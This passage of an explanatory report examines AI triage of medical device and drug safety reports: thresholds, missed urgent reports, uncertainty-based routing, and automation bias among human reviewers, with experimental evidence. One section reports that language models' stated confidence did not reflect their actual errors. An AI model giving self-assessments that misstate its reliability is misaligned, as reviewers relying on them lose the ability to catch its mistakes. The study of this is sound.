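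Scores can also measure different things. Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, has an AI tool called TRICIA for assessing incoming reports of serious device incidents. In *Federated learning*, Horst, Loustalot and colleagues (2025) propose that several regulators train it together without exchanging their reports. They have so far tried this only on synthetic data. They point out that one authority may want to predict how badly an event hurt the patient, and another how likely similar events are. A dangerous fault that hurt nobody would score low on the first measure and could score high on the second.

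Regulators are at an early stage with such scores. Swissmedic still listed risk-based classification of incoming incident reports as a goal in slides that IMDRF (2025) published. HHS's *AI Tool for Risk-based FAR Review & Decision Support* describes a related FDA tool, which classifies the risk in Field Alert Reports that drug companies send the agency about quality problems. Human reviewers use the resulting classification.

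### Setting the threshold

At the Netherlands Pharmacovigilance Centre Lareb, which collects reports on medicines, assessors already mark each report as a "case", which needs in-depth clinical review, or a "non-case", which goes into the database without one. Lieber, Gosselt and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing for automated triage and prioritization*, used 49,928 of these decisions to train and test a model that predicts which reports are cases. They suggest that assessors could start with the reports most likely to be cases and that, if reports increase but staffing does not, the centre could review only those with very high probabilities. The threshold would then depend on how many reports staff have time to read, regardless of how many urgent ones fall below it.

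The paper reports that the model had a recall (sensitivity) of 86.4%, a precision of 89.3% and an accuracy of 84.8%. That recall would mean the model missed about one case in seven. But only 36.5% of the reports were cases, and at that rate the recall and precision imply an accuracy of about 91%. The three figures are consistent if recall and precision refer to the non-cases, which would mean the model missed about 18% of the cases.

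The length of the free text was one of the most important predictors. Lieber and colleagues explain that Lareb requests follow-up information more often for interesting cases, and that this information goes into the same text field. The model could therefore be scoring reports partly on the attention people had already given them. A new report has not yet had any follow-up, so a short first account of a new problem could score too low.

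### One million reports

In an invented example, a regulator receives 1,000,000 reports, less than half of what the FDA receives in a year. Of these, 5,000 are urgent, meaning that an expert who read them carefully would send them for follow-up. The model flags 100,000 reports and has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 4,750 of the urgent ones.

| | Reports | Urgent reports | Frequency of urgent reports |
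|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged pile | 100,000 | 4,750 | 1 in 21 |
| Unflagged pile | 900,000 | 250 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 200 |

This model would be very useful. It flags about 100,000 reports, which at five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours to read, or a year's work for roughly five people. They would find about 4,750 urgent reports, compared with about 500 if they read 100,000 reports at random. A real office would do better than random selection by starting with the reports labelled as deaths, so the gain would be smaller in practice, but it could still be large.

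Reading the unflagged pile looks wasteful in comparison. Of its 900,000 reports, 899,750 (99.97%) are routine. Reading them all would take 75,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 40 people. They would find one urgent report every 300 hours, compared with one in less than two hours in the flagged pile. A reviewer could easily read unflagged reports for two months without finding an urgent one, and a manager would have trouble defending the expense.

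However, the 99.97% mostly reflects how rare urgent reports are. If the model flagged nothing, 99.5% of the unflagged reports would still be routine. The percentage also hardly changes when the organisation moves the threshold. The next table adds two other thresholds for the same model, again with invented sensitivities.

| Reports flagged | Sensitivity | Urgent reports missed | Share of unflagged pile that is routine |
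|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 98% | 100 | 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 250 | 99.97% |
| 50,000 | 85% | 750 | 99.92% |

Cutting the number of flagged reports from 200,000 to 50,000 saves 12,500 hours of reading but leaves another 650 urgent reports unread. The share of routine reports falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so anyone who judges the threshold by that share will think the change did almost no harm. Horst and colleagues mention a better measure, the percentage of high-risk cases that the system misses. They expect regulators to disagree about what level is good enough, and think regulators would have to keep revisiting the figure after agreeing on one.

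### When the missed reports have a common cause

The harm from the 250 missed reports depends on which ones they are. A regulator needs to notice that a device has a fault, which it can do without seeing every report. If the model's misses were spread evenly, reviewers would miss about ten of the 200 urgent reports about a fault and still see the other 190.

Misses are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because a model tends to give similar scores to similar narratives. Suppose a software update causes one type of pump to deliver a whole bag at once, and 200 urgent reports describe this in words that resemble routine complaints about the display. The model misses all 200, along with 50 of the other 4,800 urgent reports. Its overall sensitivity is still 95%, but it catches about 99% of the urgent reports about familiar faults and none of those about the new one.

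Accuracy in MADE drops sharply on rare codes, which makes this kind of failure plausible. A new fault that had obviously killed someone would probably get a high score whatever its code. The greater danger is a new fault that has so far caused only near misses, or one that reporters describe mildly because they don't yet understand it.

Human analysts used to look for such faults as a separate step. The FDA's *Ensuring the Safety of Marketed Medical Devices* (2006) explains that CDRH first triaged incoming reports for high-risk issues, such as the deaths of children. Analysts also reviewed reports individually for rare or unexpected events and for events that occurred more often than expected. A priority score can take over much of the triage, but the individual review requires somebody to read reports that did not look alarming.

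### Reading, sampling or closing the unflagged pile

In the most cautious arrangement, the score affects only the order in which people read the reports. They still open every report, so a low score only causes a delay. Swissmedic could probably manage this, since its roughly 5,500 reports from 2023 would take about 460 hours to read at five minutes each.

Ranking can also help correct a wrong label. Bergman, Dürlich and colleagues (2023) used language models at the Swedish Medical Products Agency to predict whether a drug report was serious from its free text and adverse event terms (*BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports*). They aimed to find reports that arrived with the wrong label and assess them sooner. A similar model could do the same for device reports that describe a death but were filed under another label.

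For the FDA, reading everything in order of priority would be much harder. It received about 180,000 device reports in 2004 and entered about 160,000 in its database. In 2006 the agency acknowledged that the volume exceeded CDRH's ability to enter or review the data consistently, and thought that more triage technology might help. In 2009 an inspector general found that analysts first read fewer than a third of reports within 30 days and fewer than half within 60, according to HealthLeaders Media. These delays long predate language models, and the number of reports has grown more than tenfold since 2004.

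If reports arrive faster than people can read them, new ones with high scores keep moving ahead of old ones with low scores. Reviewers never reach the bottom of the list, so the reports there are effectively closed without anyone having decided to close them. The organisation could set a maximum waiting time, but it would need enough staff to meet it.

It takes less time to read the flagged reports and a random sample of the rest. In the example, a 1% sample contains 9,000 reports and takes 750 hours to read. On average it would include only two or three of the 250 missed reports, so it is mainly useful for estimating how many the model misses, if it is large enough. A sample can also expose a cluster. This one has an 87% chance of containing at least one of the 200 reports about the faulty software update, and a reviewer who recognised the problem could then search all the reports for similar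 narratives.

Automatic closure takes the least staff time, because the system codes and stores the unflagged reports and nobody reads them. Lareb does much the same with its non-cases, except that people choose them. Closed reports can still contribute to statistics, which might show, for instance, that one brand of pump has far more battery failures than its competitors. But Lieber and colleagues note that statistical methods need a minimum number of reports and ignore the clinical details in each one. Most of the safety signals at Lareb still come from assessors who review individual reports.

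An unread report can't reveal a fault, even if it describes one clearly, so closing reports unread can also make them seem worthless. FDA Law Blog's *The MDR Reporting System Badly Needs Reform* argued for abolishing malfunction reports after the inspector general found that FDA analysts had read only a tiny percentage of them. According to the blog, this meant that "no one can argue that these reports provide essential information". Malfunction reports do burden manufacturers, and many probably are of little use, but the fact that so few of them are read is poor evidence of that.

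### Unopened reports and misjudged reports

Suppose one of the 250 is the report whose last line mentions that the nurse found the patient without a pulse. If the office closes unflagged reports automatically, nobody reads it, and the failure comes from the decision to design the queue that way rather than from a reviewer's judgement. If the office reads every report, a reviewer may still open this one and dismiss it because of its low priority, which is automation bias.

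The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical does nothing for reports they never see, but lowering the threshold or having them read a sample of the reports below it can help. Lowering the threshold does little if reviewers then dismiss the extra reports because of their scores. If they opened all 250 urgent reports but dismissed 150 because of their scores, the organisation would have paid for 75,000 hours of reading to recover 100.

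An organisation can tell the two failures apart only if it logs which reports people opened, how long they spent on them and what label was on the screen. The inspector general found that FDA analysts had documented little of their reviews, which made it hard to trace what happened after a particular event. According to the FDA's *2024 CDRH Safety Report* (2024), the center evaluates and analyses reports further "when necessary", but the document doesn't explain how staff decide when to do so.

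### Passing doubtful reports to a person

With a single threshold, a plainly routine report and one that scores just below the cutoff get the same treatment. Routing by uncertainty also sends a report to a person if the model's output for it is uncertain, even if its score is low.

How well this works depends on whether the model is unsure about the reports it misjudged. In the example, suppose reviewers have time to read another 50,000 reports. If they chose at random from the unflagged pile, they would find about 14 of the 250 urgent reports. They would find all 250 if the model's uncertainty perfectly identified its mistakes.

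Agarwal and colleagues tested this for problem codes in MADE, using a measure called the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). They ranked the test reports by the model's uncertainty and removed the most uncertain ones first. As they went along, they measured how well the model's codes matched the reference codes on the remaining reports. They compared the improvement with two alternatives, removing reports at random and removing the worst-coded reports first, which is the best possible order. Plotting the match against the share of reports removed gives a curve for each method, and

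PRR = (area between the model's curve and the random curve) ÷ (area between the best possible curve and the random curve).

A PRR of 1 means the model's uncertainty puts the reports in the best possible order, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score of 0.63 means the model achieves 63% of the possible improvement over random removal, not that it catches 63% of its errors.

| Model and set-up | PRR |
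|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to write out the codes | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted, no reasoning | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to give every label a probability | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted, with reasoning | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted, with reasoning | 0.05 |

The PRR of 0.63 was the best of any model. The version of Llama that gives every label a probability was more accurate at assigning codes, but its uncertainty was less useful, so an organisation may have to choose between accurate coding and useful uncertainty. The prompted reasoning models scored between 0.05 and 0.34, and Agarwal and colleagues consider them unsuitable for this kind of routing without further calibration. Agarwal and colleagues could not calculate a PRR for GPT-5 because its interface does not provide the word-by-word probabilities the method needs.

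A simpler approach is to ask the model how confident it is. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with two prompted non-reasoning models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B, and got PRRs of 0.00 and 0.01. Using word-by-word probabilities, the same models reached 0.60 and 0.54, and comparing five answers to the same prompt gave 0.57 and 0.51. The models' outputs therefore contained useful information about their errors that their stated confidence did not reflect. The researchers asked for the codes and the confidence in a single prompt, and suggest that a separate question might work better. Newer models may also have improved. A reviewer who sees "95% confident" next to a label should still want to know how the number was produced.

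### Doubt about what the model left out

Another weakness of the set-up behind the 0.63 is that the model provides probabilities only for the codes it writes out. To measure its doubt about the others, Agarwal and colleagues would have had to make it list every code that did not apply, which was impractical with more than a thousand codes. The version that gives every label a probability does not have this problem. If it puts cardiac arrest just below the cut-off, the system can send the report to a person for that reason.

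This matters because when a model misses harm, it has often left out a label. For the pump report, a model might write "Battery Problem" with near certainty and leave out the patient's condition. Its measured uncertainty would be low, and the report would pass as safe to leave unread. The PRR does penalise omissions, since a missing code worsens the match with the reference, but a model can have a good average PRR and still make confident omissions in a few serious reports. An organisation could reduce the risk by asking the model separately about a few outcomes, such as whether the patient died, and measuring its uncertainty about each answer.

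### Ambiguous cases

A model can also refer a case to a person by flagging that the evidence or the rules do not settle it. Han, Young and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *PSEBench* on a related task, deciding whether a hospital event is reportable under Minnesota's list of 29 serious events. They generated 5,074 synthetic cases from the state's rules, using real Japanese incident reports for style and setting. Two patient safety experts checked 90 of the cases and agreed with the intended answer in 87.

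In 3,455 cases the model had all the facts it needed. Another 1,362 lacked a decisive fact, which the model could ask for. In the remaining 257 the facts were complete, but the rules either didn't cover the case or contradicted each other, so the correct answer was "uncertain" and the case should have gone to a person.

| Model | Correct on complete cases | Ambiguous cases called uncertain | Ambiguous cases called reportable |
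|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 66.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6% | 65.4% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 7.8% | 72.4% |

GPT-5 did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on complete cases but hardly ever flagged ambiguous ones. So a model's high accuracy on clear cases is a poor guide to whether it will refer ambiguous ones to a person.

If people read every report that a model calls reportable or uncertain, the only ambiguous cases they miss are those it calls non-reportable. By subtraction, that is about 1% of ambiguous cases for GPT-5.5, 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20% for GPT-5. GPT-5.5 and Gemini call nearly the same share of these cases uncertain, but people would miss about three of the 257 with GPT-5.5 and about 28 with Gemini.

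Models also differed in how often they asked for missing facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked no question in 9.4% of the cases with a missing fact, GPT-5.5 in 16.0% and GPT-OSS-120B in 77.1%. Device analysts also choose whether to ask a manufacturer for more information before deciding what to do with a report.

Real reports are messier than these synthetic ones, and Minnesota's rules are more explicit than any definition of an urgent device report. The tendency to call ambiguous cases reportable errs on the side of caution, but Han and colleagues point out that too many false alarms can overwhelm the people who have to check them. When staff are limited, each false alarm takes time away from another report.

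## How seeing the model's label changes a reviewer's judgement

Suppose the regulator in the example hires enough people to read all 1,000,000 reports, which takes about 83,000 hours, and shows them the model's label on each one. A miss now means that a reviewer opened an urgent report and judged it routine. The label can make this less likely if it is right and more likely if it is wrong.

The following calculation assumes three miss rates. Without a model, reviewers miss 10% of urgent reports. With the model's labels on the screen, they miss 2% of the urgent reports it flags and 50% of those it labels routine.

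| | Urgent reports | Missed without the model | Missed with the labels | Missed if the "routine" label had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,750 | 475 | 95 | 95 |
| Labelled routine | 250 | 25 | 125 | 25 |
| Total | 5,000 | 500 | 220 | 120 |

In general, for U urgent reports, a model with sensitivity s, and miss rates f for flagged reports and r for reports labelled routine,

misses = U × [s × f + (1 − s) × r] = 5,000 × [0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.50] = 220.

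On these assumptions, the labels are worth having because they cut misses by more than half, from 500 to 220. Even reviewers who dismissed all 250 urgent reports that the model mislabelled as routine would miss only 345 in total. If reviewers read those 250 as carefully as they would have without a model, they would miss only 120 in total. Automation bias therefore causes 100 misses, about a quarter of the 380 that the model could have prevented.

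Seeing the label also concentrates the misses among urgent reports that the model labels routine. These make up 5% of the urgent reports but 57% of the misses, and reviewers do five times worse on them than they would with no model. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) points out that a medical aid can reduce the risk for the average patient and still increase it for a particular group. Here that group would be people whose devices fail in ways the model handles badly.

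How much this matters depends on how many reports a fault produces. Of the 200 reports about the faulty pump software, all labelled routine, reviewers would catch 100 instead of 180, which is still enough to reveal the fault if somebody connects them. A fault with only three reports so far is easier to miss. If misses are independent, the chance that reviewers miss all three reports rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 8.

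The benefit also depends heavily on the model's sensitivity. If the miss rates stayed the same, there would be 460 misses with a model at 85% sensitivity, and below about 83% there would be more than the 500 that reviewers miss on their own. In practice the miss rates would probably change, because reviewers may check a weaker model's labels more carefully.

### Why reviewers notice less

Several psychological mechanisms could lead a reviewer to accept a "routine" label on the pump report whose last line mentions a patient without a pulse.

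In a 2010 review of automation research, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias mainly in terms of attention. People with several things to do give less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling. A reviewer with a long queue may therefore skim the reports labelled routine to save time for the flagged ones. This can be deliberate. Alberdi and colleagues cite the view that operators often know an aid is imperfect but depend on it anyway, to save their concentration for other tasks. A reviewer can also look at the last line of a report without taking it in.

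A model's false alarms can take up a reviewer's attention even if the reviewer doesn't trust the model. In the example, 95,250 of the 100,000 flagged reports are routine, and the reviewer has to recognise each one as a false alarm. Alberdi and colleagues argue that the resulting time pressure can cause misses even when the reviewer isn't complacent.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people labelled quotations with or without suggestions from a language model. All five annotators agreed 8% of the time without assistance and 38% when GPT-4's suggestions appeared as already highlighted labels. Five people who accept the same wrong label also agree perfectly, so higher agreement does not prove that the labels are better, though it is often taken as a sign of quality. A regulator that checks its reviewers by comparing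 them with each other could mistake anchoring for accuracy.

Checking a proposed code also takes effort, and disagreeing with it usually takes more. A reviewer may be able to accept the code with one click, but replacing it means searching through some two thousand others. A tired reviewer might leave a nearly right code in place.

Seeing the label can also make reviewers feel less responsible for the judgement. Psychologists call the reduced effort people make on shared tasks *social loafing*. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) extended the idea to machines by having people inspect circuit boards that a robot had already checked. A reviewer who receives a report that the model has already labelled is in a similar position. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, past research did not find loafing when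 the partner was only moderately reliable, and a poor partner can even make people work harder. There is therefore more reason to worry about loafing as the model improves.

Finally, people in visual search experiments miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they stop looking sooner and partly because they become reluctant to report a target. Reviewers should have this problem most with reports labelled routine, of which only one in 3,600 is urgent.

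### Ability and readiness

These mechanisms can affect how well a reviewer tells urgent reports from routine ones and how readily they call a report urgent. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to the oversight of AI in general, treating the overseer as someone who searches for cues that something is wrong.

The theory assumes that each report leaves the reviewer with an impression of danger, which can be weak or strong. Urgent reports leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer calls a report urgent if the impression exceeds some threshold. With a hit rate H (the share of urgent reports called urgent) and a false-alarm rate F (the share of routine reports called urgent),

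d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F) and threshold = −Φ⁻¹(F).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. d′ is the distance between the average urgent report and the average routine report, so it measures how well the reviewer can tell the two apart. Researchers usually call d′ sensitivity, but here that word refers only to the share of urgent reports that the model flags. The threshold measures how much evidence the reviewer needs before calling a report urgent, and a higher number means more evidence. Many papers measure the threshold from the midpoint between the two groups and call it c.

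The example so far gives only miss rates, so we also assume that reviewers send 5% of routine reports for follow-up when they see no label. The table shows two ways a "routine" label could raise the miss rate from 10% to 50%.

| | Urgent reports caught | Routine reports sent for follow-up | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| "Routine" label, reviewer demands more evidence | 50% | 0.17% | 2.93 | 2.93 |
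| "Routine" label, reviewer reads less carefully | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Both reviewers miss 125 of the 250 urgent reports in the pile. The stricter one reads the whole report carefully but wants stronger proof before overruling the model, and so sends only about 1,500 of the 899,750 routine reports for follow-up, instead of 45,000. The careless one skims, misses the line about the pulse, and still sends 45,000 routine reports for follow-up. Real reviewers would probably do some of both.

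Counting misses alone would not distinguish these reviewers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly argues that a test of how well people check AI output rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors they catch. A reviewer who called every report urgent would get full marks. The test also has to include correct content and count how often people wrongly change it.

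Small tests need a correction too. If a reviewer catches all four urgent reports in a test, H is 100% and d′ is infinite. The usual remedy is to add one half to the hits and one to the number of urgent reports, so H becomes 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90%.

Skimming mainly reduces d′. Anchoring and the expectation that urgent reports are rare probably affect the threshold more than d′, though they can also lead a reviewer to stop reading early. Alberdi and colleagues make a similar distinction between "reduced search" and a "raised diagnostic threshold", and warn that a measure against one may not help with the other.

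The form of assistance can also matter. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people weigh hypotheses. Recommendations changed how much evidence people considered sufficient, while people using the hypothesis-driven systems had thresholds close to those of people without AI. Overall accuracy can stay the same when the threshold changes, because fewer false alarms can offset more misses.

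### How much more evidence is reasonable

A reviewer who raises the threshold after seeing a "routine" label may be right to do so, because the label carries information worth using. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person with an alert system does best with two thresholds, a lower one when the system gives an alert and a higher one when it does not.

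Signal detection theory also gives the best threshold. If correct decisions cost nothing, the reviewer should call a report urgent when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an urgent report as from a routine one, where

β = (routine reports ÷ urgent reports) × (cost of a needless follow-up ÷ cost of a missed urgent report).

The whole queue contains 199 routine reports for every urgent one. The ratio is about 20 to 1 among flagged reports and 3,599 to 1 among those labelled routine. A reviewer who sees a "routine" label is therefore justified in demanding evidence about 18 times as strong before judging the report urgent as they would without the label.

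Suppose the unaided reviewers' threshold was the best one for their priorities. Their hit and false-alarm rates would then imply that they consider one missed urgent report as bad as about 117 needless follow-ups. Reviewers with the same ability and priorities who adjusted perfectly to the labels would miss about 2% of the urgent reports that the model flagged and 38% of those it labelled routine. In total, they would miss about 190 urgent reports and send 22,000 routine ones for follow-up, compared with 500 and 50,000 without the model.

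The first calculation therefore overstated the waste for reviewers who raise their thresholds, because it counted all 100 extra misses. About 70 of those misses would come with avoiding some 41,000 needless follow-ups, and only about 30 would come from deferring too much. Reviewers who only skim avoid no follow-ups, so all 100 of their extra misses are waste.

Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "over-reliance" partly because operators who know their organisation can handle only so many alarms may sensibly become stricter when an aid starts to produce more of them. They may then miss some targets they would have caught alone, while missing fewer overall.

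However, the reasonable miss rate of 38% depends on some generous assumptions. One is that the urgent reports the model misses look as alarming to a person as other urgent reports do. Both the model and the reviewer may well miss a mildly worded report, in which case reviewers would miss more than 10% of the 250 even without a label. A missed report could also matter far more than 117 follow-ups if it is the first sign of a new fault.

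Above all, the reviewer would need to know how informative the label is for the report at hand. The model labels every urgent report about the updated pump "routine", so that label is no reason to relax. But the reviewer knows at best the model's average performance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people's general readiness to accept AI advice, and shows that more acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when the person is more accurate. A model could be more accurate than reviewers across the whole queue but less accurate on new faults, so a habit of agreeing with it would usually help but would do harm when a new fault appears.

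### The simulator experiments

The first experiments on automation bias used flight simulations. Pilots with an automated aid made both omission and commission errors, and researchers then repeated the work with students, who were easier to recruit in large numbers. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999.

Eighty students did several tasks at once on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered a red zone. The session had 100 such events across eight trials of just over eight minutes each. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

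The aid gave correct instructions for 88 of the events. It failed to announce six others, and for the remaining six it recommended something the instruments contradicted. The students without the aid faced the same events, so the researchers could compare how often each group missed the six unannounced ones.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six unannounced events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
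| Correct responses, of the 88 events with correct instructions | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% in the other group, yet they did better overall. This is the pattern in the million-report example, where assistance improves the total and the errors gather where the machine fails. (The report's discussion gives the aided group's success rate on the six events as 65%, but 2.44 misses leave 59%.)

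Commission errors were even more common. On average, the aided students followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, even though a correct instrument was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

The results fit some of the proposed mechanisms better than others. The aided and unaided students did not differ significantly on the joystick task, though one might expect the aided students to do better if the aid had freed attention for other work. Both groups found the experiment equally difficult and reported the same effort. On average, the aided students underestimated the aid, judging that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

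Diffused responsibility has more support as an explanation. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But the correlations come from only 39 people, who answered the questions after the task. Some may have followed the aid for other reasons and explained it this way afterwards. The report is inconsistent about the effect of trust. Its table suggests that students made fewer errors if they thought the aid failed more often, but according to its text, those who considered the aid most reliable made fewer errors.

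In a second experiment, 144 students worked either alone or in pairs. They averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. Neither having a partner nor adding the word "Verify" to the aid's recommendations made a significant difference to either type of error. Training that explained both types reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. Each combination of conditions had only eight crews, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a second reviewer who sees the same label will catch what the first one missed.

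These numbers should not be applied directly to report review. The students had ten seconds to react and a joystick in one hand, while a reviewer can take several minutes and reread a sentence. But the students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, while checking a label means reading the report. The aid also failed in 12 of 100 events, which gave the students regular chances to discover its weaknesses, whereas only one in 3,600 of the "routine" labels in the example is wrong.

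### An experiment with 2,784 annotators

More recent evidence comes from data annotation, where people often start from a machine's suggestions. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in its passage on automation bias. It reports that people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. This summary is accurate, but the original paper's findings are more complicated.

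In that paper, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had US participants look at ten tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had written all the suggestions themselves, so that they could control the errors. They varied three things at random:

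- Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and others only had to mark it as incorrect.
- The suggestions for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone then saw the same suggestions for the other seven tables, of which four were wrong. The researchers scored only these seven.

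Participants who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and there was no difference in a regression that controlled for other factors. In signal detection terms, the extra effort seems to have raised the threshold for objecting without making people worse at recognising errors. The higher threshold would still matter in a report queue, where accepting a wrong "routine" label can do much more harm than questioning a correct one.

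Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a meaningful effect. The result for the suggestions is surprising, because Bengio and colleagues cite other research in which people's early experience with a system strongly shaped their later behaviour. Three tables may have been too few to form a lasting impression. Beck and colleagues also suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that people were already doing their best.

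Attitudes to AI were the best predictor of performance. Participants with a favourable view let more errors through and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. This part of the study was not randomised, and only 1,230 of the participants had completed the attitude survey, which ran a week earlier. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which also favoured sceptics. In a queue where 99.97% of the "routine" labels are right, the same suspicion would mostly lead to needless follow-ups.

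How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the definitions. They did worst on a table where only 21% accepted the suggestion, which was correct but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical distinction in emissions accounting.

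Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones, and their total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower participants were somewhat more accurate in the regression. A manager who sees in the log that a reviewer spent a minute on a report therefore learns little about whether the reviewer checked the label.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused or prevented. It can show what made people more or less willing to overrule a machine.

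### How close annotation is to report coding

Beck and colleagues based their hypotheses on research into the coding of survey answers, in which one person assigns a code to a free-text answer and another checks it. A reviewer who checks a model's codes for a device report does nearly the same job as the second person. Each reads a text and decides whether to accept the proposed code or choose a better one from a list of categories.

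According to the survey research, reviewers accept wrong codes for four reasons. They try to save mental effort, rely on shortcuts, defer to sources they like or consider competent, and assume the system has some logic behind its choices. That assumption would explain why a reviewer might trust the model's code over the pump's event log.

The low score for errors of definition is probably the most relevant to device reports. A reviewer will easily notice a code for a broken screen on a report about a needle, but choosing between "Pumping Stopped" and "Use of Incorrect Control/Treatment Settings" requires understanding both the pump and the coding rules. Experienced reviewers should do much better at this than the participants, who were online workers without special knowledge of emissions accounting. Beck and colleagues caution that experts may behave differently, so experiments with clinicians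 and drug safety staff are more informative on this point.

Other differences could make automation bias worse in report review. The participants checked ten tables, too few for fatigue or boredom to have much effect, whereas a reviewer may check dozens of reports a day for years. Each answer was in a table on the same screen, but the decisive fact in a device report can be hard to find in a late follow-up. Participants had to type at most one number to overrule the suggestion, while a reviewer who overrules a "routine" label may have to explain the decision, write to the manufacturer and keep the case open until a reply arrives.

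## Experiments with clinicians and drug safety reviewers

Studies of clinicians are a better guide to how device reviewers behave than studies of students or online annotators. Clinicians weigh evidence about patients in their work, and drug safety reviewers often have clinical training. Several research teams have given clinicians advice from a real or simulated AI system, some of it wrong, and measured how closely their judgements followed it.

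### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each mammogram, but the researchers controlled the suggestions so they could choose which ones were wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

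| Experience | Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was correct | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), which adds that the very experienced radiologists had practiced for more than 15 years on average. Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was correct but a large difference when it was wrong, although the very experienced group had only five people. Even they gave the wrong category more often than the right one after a wrong suggestion.

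Nobody in the experiment read without suggestions, so the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If an inexperienced radiologist would get 60% right alone (an invented figure), correct suggestions would add 20 points and wrong ones would take away 40.

Overall accuracy also depends on how often the system is wrong. In the main set, where 30% of the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced group averaged about 62% correct. If 5% were wrong and the group reacted to suggestions in the same way, it would average about 77%.

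Labeling an urgent report "routine" is most like an AI system missing a cancer on a mammogram. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study of this kind of error. The median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Readers also fixated less and looked for less time in those cases, which suggests that they searched less thoroughly, not just that they required stronger evidence before disagreeing with the AI.

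In that study the miss rate rose 32 points, from 29% to 61%. The million-report example assumed that the miss rate for urgent reports labelled routine would rise 40 points, from 10% to 50%. With a 32-point rise, reviewers would miss 105 of those 250 reports instead of 125, so the assumption was somewhat pessimistic but plausible.

### Physicians trained to check AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences. The 44 participants were physicians registered in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. Between June and August 2025, they each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could use conventional resources and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

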